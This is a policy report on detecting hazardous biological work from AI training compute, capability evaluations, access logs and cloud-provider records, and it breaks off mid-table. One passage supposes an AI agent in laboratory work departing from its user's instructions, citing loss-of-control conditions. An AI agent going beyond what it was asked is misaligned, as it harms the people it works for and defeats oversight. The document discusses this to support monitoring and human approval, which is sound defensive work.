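# Detecting hazardous biological work from compute use and AI capability evaluations

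## What hazardous biological work could AI signals reveal, and to whom?

Biosecurity is the effort to keep dangerous biological agents away from people who would misuse them. It has relied mainly on physical controls, such as laboratory rules, lists of restricted pathogens, export permits, and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. Biologists now do part of their work with artificial intelligence (AI), and developing and using AI also creates records. Training a model takes computing power, which someone has to supply. Developers test finished models to find out what they can do, and companies that sell access to a model can see what customers ask it. The hope is that these records could reveal dangerous biological work while there is still time to intervene.

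### Hazardous work and dual use

Hazardous biological work is work that could produce or improve a biological agent able to cause mass harm, whether or not that is the aim. The closest official definition comes from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and that could do serious damage to society. Broadly, the outcomes involve making an agent more dangerous or harder to counter, or bringing back one that has died out.

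This definition does not require malice, so a scientist who wants a better vaccine can meet it by accident. It also has no fixed list of organisms to check against. The government calls the policy a shift from lists to risk, and experts have to judge whether a bad outcome is likely enough to matter. Software can match a name to a list, but making that expert judgement from a cloud-computing bill or a chat log is much harder.

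The policy also leaves most purely computational research unrestricted, even the use of models to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply when an applicant for federal funds proposes to make such an agent. AI signals capture the computational stage best, and because the policy mostly permits that stage, a signal from it will rarely be evidence of a breach.

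Knowledge and tools are called dual-use when they can serve both medicine and weapons. To design a vaccine, researchers need to learn how a pathogen causes disease and escapes the immune system. Someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous needs many of the same facts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who had Claude, the company's AI model, draft a grant application about how a family of viruses disables the body's defences. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but Anthropic judged the knowledge equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen its ability to disable those defences.

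Even the people doing the work may not know what it is for. Anthropic cites the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed their research was basic or defensive because nobody had told them the programme's goal. If scientists can be wrong about the purpose of their own work, a record of what they typed will not establish that purpose.

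Treating all such work as suspect also has drawbacks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports warnings from infectious disease and biosafety experts that the new US restrictions could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. The government acknowledges in a footnote that some of this research contributes to medical countermeasures and that reviewers should weigh this benefit.

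### Two kinds of model, and the laboratory beyond them

A general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, learns mostly from text and can be used in many fields. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) explained early on why this difference matters for security. He argued that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to more people, while biological design tools could enable people who are already skilled to cause greater harm than before. He called most of this speculative at the time.

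Steph Guerra (2026), a biosecurity researcher at the American think tank RAND, now uses slightly finer categories: help for a person trying to acquire a weapon, help in getting round the controls on materials, and designs that do not exist in nature. The first mainly concerns general-purpose models and the last biological ones, though the distinction has become less clear. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins on its own that worked in laboratory tests. Some biological models now take requests in plain language.

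For detection, the more important difference is who can monitor use. A handful of companies make the leading general-purpose models, and most people reach those models through the companies' own servers. Biological AI models come from many research groups in many countries. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, attributes their openness partly to biomedicine's strong tradition of open science. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey team examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can copy and run, its developer can't see how that copy is used.

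A digital design can't infect anyone by itself. Someone still has to obtain materials, grow something and test it in a laboratory. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, such as manual skill, that is hard to write down. Sandbrink points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, which had a trained virologist and written protocols and still failed. Chan and colleagues say that, on the evidence so far, AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. Thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch without any AI tool, according to Halstead, and work done that way leaves no AI signal.

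AI developers sometimes see signs of laboratory work when users bring their results back to the model. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, the labels on a researcher's data suggested that the group probably had physical samples. In a weapons case from the same report, a group test-fired a guided rocket and returned within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. Automation could reveal more laboratory work, because software-run robots can log what they do. But Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, found that laboratory robots were not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually needed manual work. For now, monitoring physical work falls mostly to others, especially the companies that make DNA to order.

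### Who might be doing it

The obvious target of detection is a person who asks a company's chatbot for help with an experiment. The company can see the requests, at least in principle, and can close the person's account.

A university group, a company or a ministry can develop a biological AI model without involving an outside model provider. It can train a new model or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The developer still leaves evidence in its demand for computing power and, if it chooses to test the model and publish the results, in a record of what the model can do. Many developers of hazardous models will mean no harm, but the danger may lie in what somebody else does with a model after its release.

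The newest subject is an AI agent, a model that plans its own steps and carries them out with software or laboratory equipment. The user's request may be innocent, but the agent may go beyond it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names three conditions for people to lose control of an AI system: the system must be capable enough, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and run somewhere that gives it the opportunity. These conditions were written for AI systems in general, but they also apply to biological work. They also show why monitoring users is not enough. If the agent departs from its instructions, the user's messages will look harmless, and the evidence will be in the log of the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues therefore want such systems to record every tool call and experimental step, and to wait for human approval before any safety-critical action.

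### "Could it help?" and "Is someone doing this?"

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, including whether it could help with hazardous biological work. It doesn't detect whether anyone is actually doing such work, though people in this field conflate the two questions. The evaluation takes place in a controlled setting, and its result would be the same if nobody in the world were interested in biological weapons.

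Press coverage of the Anthropic report shows how easily evidence of capability is confused with evidence of activity. Anthropic had written that evaluations give evidence of capability but cannot demonstrate that anyone would use it to develop a weapon. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* attaches that remark to the company's five cases of actual use, as though those cases were the evidence of capability. They are evidence of activity. In one case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning work on a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, using only Anthropic's weakest class of models. By the company's estimate, those models supplied mostly clerical help. A capability evaluation would have correctly rated them as little use for such work, even though the research was under way.

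A model may be highly capable even if all its users are harmless, so a high score on a capability evaluation does not show how much danger there is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main gap in the evidence is how to estimate risk from demonstrated capability. Studies of real weapons work are rare and expensive, and law and ethics limit what anyone may try.

Each of the three signals bears on these questions in its own way:

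| Signal | Who holds it | Which question it bears on | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: how much computing power someone uses, and when | Cloud companies and data-centre owners; the developer; a regulator, where the law demands a report | Capability, indirectly, since a large training run may yield a strong model. Activity only in the thin sense that somebody is training or running something | During training, before the model is finished; again whenever it runs |
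| Capability evaluations: results of tests on a model | The developer; outside or government testers who have access | Capability only | After training, usually before release, sometimes again later |
| Access patterns: who uses a model, for what, how often, over how long and with which tools | The company that runs the model; sometimes a reseller in between; no outsider, if the user runs an open-weight model privately | Activity | After release, during use |

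Compute is the earliest and crudest of these signals. Governments have nonetheless set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a developer has duties. Access patterns come last and reveal the most about a particular person, provided that someone looks at more than one conversation. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on catching misuse of AI, tests this on 336 scenarios by comparing a detector that judges each session alone with others that carry information across a user's sessions. Information from several sessions can help because a project may look worrying as a whole even when each part looks ordinary.

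No single body holds all three. A large AI company comes closest, but only for its own models. Governments see little unless someone reports to them, and Anthropic claims that model providers now have a view of real-world use that governments lack. Anthropic is describing its own importance, but the claim is hard to dismiss because the logs are on its servers. The logs do not always identify people. One account in Anthropic's report turned out to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller.

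### Three invented actors

Imagine a vaccine laboratory, a covert state programme and a lone novice, and ask what each would leave behind.

The vaccine laboratory studies a dangerous family of viruses, legally and under its own name. It rents cloud computers to fine-tune a biological AI model. Its staff ask a general-purpose model questions every day, many of which sound alarming because of the subject. It may also have joined a trusted access scheme, under which vetted users get capabilities that the provider withholds from the public. The laboratory therefore leaves many compute and access records. If it tests its model and publishes the results, it also leaves a capability record.

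The covert state programme aims to produce a weapon and is hidden inside an ordinary research institute. It can run downloaded models on its own machines, where outsiders see almost nothing. If its scientists use a foreign company's model, the traces they leave may look just like the vaccine laboratory's, and some of them may believe they work in one. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give states a smaller gain, relative to what they can already do, than it gives weaker actors. They add that a modest gain for a state could still matter more in absolute terms, because a state has specialists and equipment to make use of it.

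A lone novice does not train AI models or own a laboratory, so the only trace is a set of conversations with a chatbot, perhaps a short one. That trace may be the plainest of all, because a novice is the most likely to say outright what the help is for. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that an actor is not very sophisticated. Capability evaluations cannot find this person, but a provider can use them to judge how much to worry if such a person exists. They indicate how much uplift the model could give, meaning how much better someone does a task with it than with other resources such as the internet.

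A detector that ranked these three by the sheer volume of suspicious-looking data would put the vaccine laboratory first.

### What makes an alarm worth having

All three signals are proxies for something a government wants to know but cannot observe, which is whether a project threatens many lives. Heavy computing use, a high test score or a flagged conversation can occur when the danger is low, and any of them can be absent when it is high.

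A proxy's usefulness depends first on its detection rate, the share of truly hazardous cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. A more sensitive detector will catch more covert programmes, but it will also flag more vaccine laboratories. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company could not determine whether the research it stopped was legitimate, and erred on the side of caution because the consequences of missing a case could be so severe. That choice is defensible for a company closing accounts, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a laboratory or a country of building a weapon.

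The base rate, meaning how common hazardous work is among all the cases examined, matters just as much and gets less attention. Far more people study dangerous pathogens to prevent disease than to cause it, so even a detector that rarely errs will mostly flag harmless people. Anthropic's figures give some indication of the proportions. It searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it regards as adversarial and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Even in this group, already selected for concern, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science.

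The detection rate may be the hardest of these quantities to learn, because a provider can count the false alarms it has investigated but not the projects it never noticed. Researchers therefore test their detectors on invented scenarios, as in *Magnet*, and the resulting detection rate holds for real programmes only to the extent that the scenarios resemble them.

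## Does training compute show which biological models are hazardous?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use training compute to identify AI models that concern them. It is a practical measure because it is a single number that developers know roughly before training starts, and obtaining it doesn't require asking a finished model dangerous questions. Among general-purpose models, the most capable have also generally been among those trained with the most compute. Training compute is harder to use for biological AI models because they are much smaller, and what they learn depends heavily on which organisms are in their data.

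### How to estimate training compute

Developers seldom publish a model's total training compute, but many publish two figures from which anyone can approximate it. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut the training data. In a chatbot's data a token is a word or part of a word. In a biological model's data it is often a single nucleotide (a letter of DNA) or a single amino acid (a building block of a protein). The usual rule of thumb is:

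training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations a computer performs per parameter for each token during training. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token, which isn't true of some designs. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, finds compute much harder to estimate for biological models than for language models because biological models come in so many different designs.

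Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute that reads and writes DNA, makes a convenient example. According to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides. That gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the largest Evo 2 took an estimated 2.2 × 10^24 operations, even if the data are rounded down to 9 trillion nucleotides, as they are by NVIDIA, whose chips and cloud service the Arc Institute used. A smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, comes to almost exactly 10^23. The original Evo had 7 billion parameters and 300 billion nucleotides of data. If it trained on those data once, it took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and the largest Evo 2 took nearly 180 times as many.

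An outsider who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The result can differ widely from the formula's. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, which matches the total in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The developers ran 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At their rated peak of about 312 trillion operations per second each, those chips could have performed 3.4 × 10^24 operations, more than five times the formula's result. Delays in moving data, waits between chips and idle time keep chips below their peak, so anyone estimating from hardware has to guess how much of the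 peak the developer achieved.

An error of that size matters less when thresholds differ by factors of ten or a thousand. A more serious limitation for biosecurity is that the formula counts every token equally, so a nucleotide from a soil bacterium adds as much to the total as one from a dangerous virus.

### The 2023 threshold for biological data

The United States once had a compute threshold specifically for biological models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government about their development plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and what they found in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department was to write a lasting definition of these models. Until then, the Order covered any model trained with more than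 10^26 operations, and any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data".

The Order did not explain why it set the biological threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. The general threshold would have covered no biological models at the time. Epoch AI found that one, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded 10^23 by a factor of six, and that more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of it. The compute used to train such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years, so on that trend many new models would have crossed the threshold within about a year. The drafters therefore seem to have set the threshold just above the compute used for most of the largest biological models. That is a sensible way to monitor the largest models, but it does not identify the amount of compute at which a model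 becomes dangerous, and the Order came with no published evidence for such a point. The one model above the threshold also came from China, where an American reporting duty would have had little force.

Epoch AI objected mainly to the word "primarily". Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included large protein and gene databases. Because most of its training data was text, it probably fell outside the biological rule, and it used far too little compute to fall under the general one. A much larger model could also have fallen outside both rules. Epoch AI estimated that a model trained with 10^25 operations would typically use about 10 trillion tokens of data, which could include every known protein sequence and still count as mostly non-biological.

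Public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, or roughly 2 trillion tokens at a few hundred amino acids each. That is equal to a fifth of the model's training data and twice as much protein data as xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained on, yet the developer would not have had to report the model. The rule was based on the share of biological data in training, but a model's biological capability depends more on the amount and type of that data.

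President Trump rescinded the Order in January 2025, before anyone could see how the threshold would work over several years. The Arc Institute presented Evo 2 the following month. Training its largest version took about 22 times as much compute as the old biological threshold.

### Which models the current laws cover

None of the main compute thresholds now in force or due to take effect singles out biological data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for the European Union's AI Act says a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate the model and reduce that risk. The provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate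 a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The European threshold of 10^23 is the same number as in Biden's Order, but its purpose is to mark the lower edge of the general-purpose category. The Commission says it is typical of a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, which by the formula would mean about 17 trillion tokens. When the guidelines appeared, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI knew of at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be. Training runs of that size are rare in biology.

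Evo 2 was trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, but it generates DNA, so it does not meet the Commission's other criterion. The law firm Freshfields points out that even a model that meets both criteria is not general-purpose if it can do only narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech. The Commission could still decide that a particular biological model is broad enough to count. But its power to designate models is poorly suited to biological models, because it involves comparing them with the most advanced models overall. A model might be dangerous in one area of virology and unable to do anything else that a leading chatbot can do.

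Three American states set a higher threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws apply to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. New York's amended law and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

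These state laws exist partly to address biological risks, and their definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's help with biological weapons if that help contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. But the laws would not apply to a specialised biological model unless it used about 45 times Evo 2's training compute. Even then, it might not qualify as a foundation model, because the Illinois General Assembly's text requires such a model to be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

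Epoch AI's 2026 survey provides the best picture of the models below these compute thresholds. Epoch AI searched the scientific literature for models released since September 2024, used language models to sort some 34,000 candidate papers, and identified 1,196 AI models relevant to biology, ranging from protein design tools to a few leading chatbots. The available estimates of their training compute ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Epoch AI compares the low end to a day of computing on a single graphics chip and estimates that a run at the high end costs in the high millions of dollars. The largest biology-specific runs still used about a hundredth of the compute used to train frontier AI models.

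| Rule | Compute threshold | Which models it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, biological rule (2023, rescinded 2025) | 10^23, if the data are primarily biological sequences | xTrimoPGLM-100B; it would also have caught the largest Evo 2 |
| Executive Order 14110, general rule | 10^26 | No specialised biological model known at the time |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Hundreds of chatbots and image or video generators; Evo 2 does not meet the second condition |
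| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | The largest general-purpose models; no biology-specific run in Epoch AI's reported range |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 | Only general-purpose models at the very top; no biology-specific run in Epoch AI's reported range |

Growth in training compute could change the last two rows, but probably not soon. Villalobos and Atanasov, who work on Epoch AI's biological database, reported in 2025 that growth had slowed notably after a rapid rise between 2017 and 2021. A related Epoch AI analysis found that training compute for the largest protein and DNA language models had grown 3.7 times a year since about May 2021, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6. At that rate, starting from Evo 2, a biological model would reach 10^26 around early 2028. Growth rates at the ends of the interval would put that point between two and five and a half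 years after Evo 2. Training compute for more specialised tools, such as those that predict a protein's shape, has grown more slowly, and the largest of these tools use about a tenth as much as the largest biological language models.

### What the number misses

There are good reasons to doubt that the biological models trained with the most compute are also the most hazardous, so bringing back a lower compute threshold for biology may not work.

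Epoch AI, whose work on frontier AI often centres on training compute, concludes that data availability and quality limit biological models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities relevant to misuse. This is an expert judgement, not an experimental result. Epoch AI's earlier report also contains some evidence that compute matters. Protein language models had gained greatly from scale, and xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed smaller models on most benchmark tasks. Developers had not run out of sequences either, since the public stock was about ten times what the leading models had used.

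These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish raw sequences from knowledge of what the sequences do. Machines read DNA cheaply, and the largest databases hold billions of entries. Experiments to determine a protein's structure or behavior are slow. The main public archive of experimentally determined protein structures held about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year. Viruses make up only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases. More compute can help a model better capture general patterns in proteins, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has made or that the developer left out. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) likewise predicts that biological AI tools will continue to depend on patterns in large datasets.

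Fine-tuning also makes it harder to judge hazard from training compute. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models started from an existing model, including 58 that started from ESM-2, a family of protein language models. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training, so a regulator who counts only the fine-tuning run will see a very small total, even though the small dataset used in that run may be the source of any hazard. If the regulator adds the original run, every model fine-tuned from the same base gets nearly the same total, whether its developer adapted it to improve an industrial enzyme or to predict the properties of a pathogen.

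Laws differ in how they count the compute used to modify a model. Illinois adds the compute for material modifications to that of the original training run, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, which is more than the total compute used to train Evo 2. Both rules are reasonable ways to decide who is responsible for a large model, but they weren't designed to detect small changes in a model's knowledge of viruses.

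Training compute can rank a less hazardous model above a more hazardous one. Evo 2 is among the largest biological models, and a threshold of 10^23 operations would flag it. But its developers deliberately excluded from its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. The threshold would not flag a far smaller model fine-tuned on detailed measurements of a dangerous virus. The smaller model might work badly, so it would not necessarily be more hazardous, but an inspector who could examine only one of the two should probably not choose by size.

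Compute figures are also missing for many models. Epoch AI's survey has estimates for only a small subset of the models it covers, and Epoch AI's earlier database had them for 163 of 361. Epoch AI also has little insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies build in-house. A legal duty to report would fill some of these gaps, but each developer would first have to work out whether the duty applied.

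### The dispute over compute thresholds

The debate over whether to use compute thresholds began with general-purpose models. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that regulators need an easy way to decide which models to examine. They prefer compute to the alternatives because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it, outsiders can check it, and it is available early in a model's life. They propose that models above the threshold get further scrutiny, such as capability evaluations, and that the results of that scrutiny, not compute alone, determine which safeguards each model needs.

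Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Better data and improvements made after training can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. She also doubted that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and concluded that the compute thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk.

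Much of this dispute depends on the purpose of the threshold. If crossing it only triggers a closer look, a false alarm leads to some paperwork and an evaluation, and Heim and Koessler can tolerate many of those. A miss is more serious, because a hazardous model below the threshold may never get the closer look that was meant to compensate for a crude filter. Their defence therefore depends on most hazardous models being trained with large amounts of compute.

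That assumption is reasonable for general-purpose models. Chatbots that can help with a broad range of scientific work have needed a great deal of training compute, and a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations directs attention to the leading companies. But as Hooker points out, smaller models are catching up, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The European law tries to address this by requiring the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes.

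Training compute looks like a poor guide to which specialised biological models are hazardous. It is still easy to measure and available early, so Heim and Koessler's practical arguments for using it hold. But they were writing about general-purpose models, and the link between compute and risk does not carry over well to biological ones, nor did they claim it would. Hooker's criticism applies more strongly here than in the field she was mostly discussing, because what a biological model learns depends so much on which data it is trained on. High compute is still a fair reason to ask a biological developer what is in the training data, but low compute does not make the question unnecessary.

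### Training data as a rival marker

If data make the difference, a regulator could examine the data directly. *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, proposed that governments concentrate on a small set of advanced biological models. It named especially sensitive biological data alongside very large training compute as grounds for scrutiny, so a modest model could deserve attention because of its training data. Executive Order 14110 had also combined compute with data, but its data test was only whether most of the material was biological, so harmless plant genes and dangerous viruses counted equally.

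Some of the best evidence that the kind of training data matters comes from models whose developers left some data out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) summarises two cases. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, excluded viral proteins from its training data, and its performance on virus-related benchmarks fell noticeably. Evo 2, which was trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, did poorly at predicting how changes to the genomes of human viruses affect them. The compute total would not have revealed the difference in either case, because a model trained without viral data can use just as many operations as one trained with it.

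Benchmark scores don't directly measure whether a model can design a working pathogen, and removing data also removes abilities that vaccine researchers want. The effect of removing data isn't permanent either. Some of the same researchers found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had left out improved its predictions for viruses outside its training data. Leaving data out is therefore a weaker safeguard for open-weight models, which users can train further. However, the finding supports the idea of using training data as a marker of hazard, because adding the relevant data increased the model's ability with a training run much smaller than the original.

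Bloomfield and colleagues propose to sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could be expected to learn from them. The name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, but there is no correspondence between the two scales. In general terms, the levels are:

| Level | What the data cover | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | No restrictions; monitoring optional |
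| BDL-1 | General composition of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave | Verified identity as well |
| BDL-3 | Properties that make viruses harmful to people | Approval for the particular use |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more harmful than the known natural forms | Screening of users in advance |

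At the upper levels, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computer system, called a trusted research environment, and could take away only checked results. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind every scientist, including those without government money. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data.

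Access controls would also create records that could help detect hazardous work. A database that requires registration can record who took which data, when and how much. Its operators could look for unusual patterns, such as a sudden surge in downloads, without reading anyone's research. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good baseline of normal activity, so false alarms are a concern. The records would show that somebody obtained sensitive data, but would give little evidence of whether they used it to build a model. A covert programme that ran its own experiments would not need access to the database.

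### Objections to restricting data

The proposal has considerable scientific backing, although accounts differ on what the backers endorsed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers support a framework for treating certain biological data like sensitive health records. According to the abstract of *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, the group endorsed a call to prevent misuse of increasingly capable AI. Researchers can agree that some data need protection without agreeing on the five levels or what each should contain.

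The most concrete worry is that data access controls would slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when researchers everywhere needed data on a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this by proposing to lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and lift the restrictions, which is least certain in the early days. The exemption also wouldn't cover data on related viruses unless officials thought to include it.

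In ordinary times, these controls would delay research. The US National Institutes of Health already controls access to individual human genetic data, and its committees can take months to decide on a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this experience and want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeal. They also want clear rules, and criticise older policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They leave the hardest part of the work to the Board, which they expect to turn the definitions into objective lists of viral families, data types and quantities.

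The proposal would restrict only new data, which limits both its burden and its benefit. It aims to act before publication because, according to an argument reported by Axios, high-risk data can't be recalled once they reach the open web. But a great deal of data is already public. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's survey with information on training data, 38 used GISAID, an existing database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. About 46% of all models in the survey share their training data. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, new data would appear elsewhere.

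The scientific premise could also be wrong. The levels place measurements of how viruses behave above plain sequences, on the assumption that a model can't work out behaviour from genetic code alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If large models learn to generalise from plentiful sequence data, they say, the framework will need revision. Compute would then become a more useful marker, because a model's capabilities would depend more on scale and less on scarce laboratory data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for researchers to test this by training otherwise identical models with and without particular datasets.

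Until those results exist, a regulator judging a biological model needs to know what data it was trained on as well as how large it was. The developer knows both, but a company that rents out the chips can measure their usage and may not be able to see the customer's dataset.

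## What can a compute provider tell about a customer's work?

Many AI developers rent chips in data centres owned by a cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud. The provider is often the only outsider who could notice a training run while it is happening. It usually knows who the customer is and how hard the chips are working, but it doesn't normally see the training data.

### What the provider's records contain

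In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that cloud providers should help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. They read the privacy policies of large and small companies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers already keep most of the records that would help with enforcement, because they need them for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention.

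| Record | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Who is paying, if the details are true |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | The most computing the customer could have done |
| Data-centre readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Whether many machines are working on one job |
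| Chip readings | How busy the processor and its memory are | Some providers do | The likely type of job, such as training |
| Code, data and settings | Training data, model design | No | The subject of the work |

The gap in the last row is deliberate, because providers promise not to inspect a customer's code or data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the machines running.

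None of these records shows what the work is for. A provider can ask, and Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare their intentions, but the provider can check only part of the answer. For example, chip readings may confirm that a customer is training a model, but they can't confirm that the model will help to design vaccines.

### Checking who the customer is

Several proposals would require cloud providers to know their customers, as banks must. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes checks on a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and the stated purpose of its work. Ordinary sign-up details are weak evidence because people can give false ones. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on who really owns a company. Such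 checks are practical only if few customers need them.

Knowing who a customer is helps a provider interpret the other records. A month of heavy computing is unsurprising from a well-known protein-design company but odd from a firm with no staff. However, checking identity would do little to detect a covert programme that uses a real research institute, with real scientists, as its cover.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed making such checks compulsory for foreign customers. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes to verify each foreign customer's identity, and report those who trained very large AI models. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, so a foreign group could have trained a biological model as large as Evo 2 without being reported.

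It is unclear whether the department issued a final version, so the rule is best treated as a proposal. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Ansari's April 2026 review still classes customer checks as a near-term option rather than one that is ready to use. According to the review, the checks are technically simple for a single provider, and the main difficulty is coordination between providers.

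### Counting chip-hours

Providers already count chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour) for billing, and customers can hardly alter the count. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which a provider would keep a running total for each customer and set warnings at chosen fractions of a regulatory threshold. If the threshold corresponded to 69,000 chip-hours, for example, the provider might contact a customer at half that total and again at four-fifths, without needing to read the customer's code.

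To convert chip-hours into operations, the provider has to guess how much of the chips' peak speed the customer achieved. The result is an upper limit on the operations used for any single model, because the customer may have divided the hours among dozens of jobs or left some chips idle. Readings of how busy the chips were can narrow the estimate.

The same arithmetic shows how much chip time a given model needs. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, meaning operations that contribute to training the model. That makes 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, so:

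chip-hours ≈ training compute ÷ (1.44 × 10^18)

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
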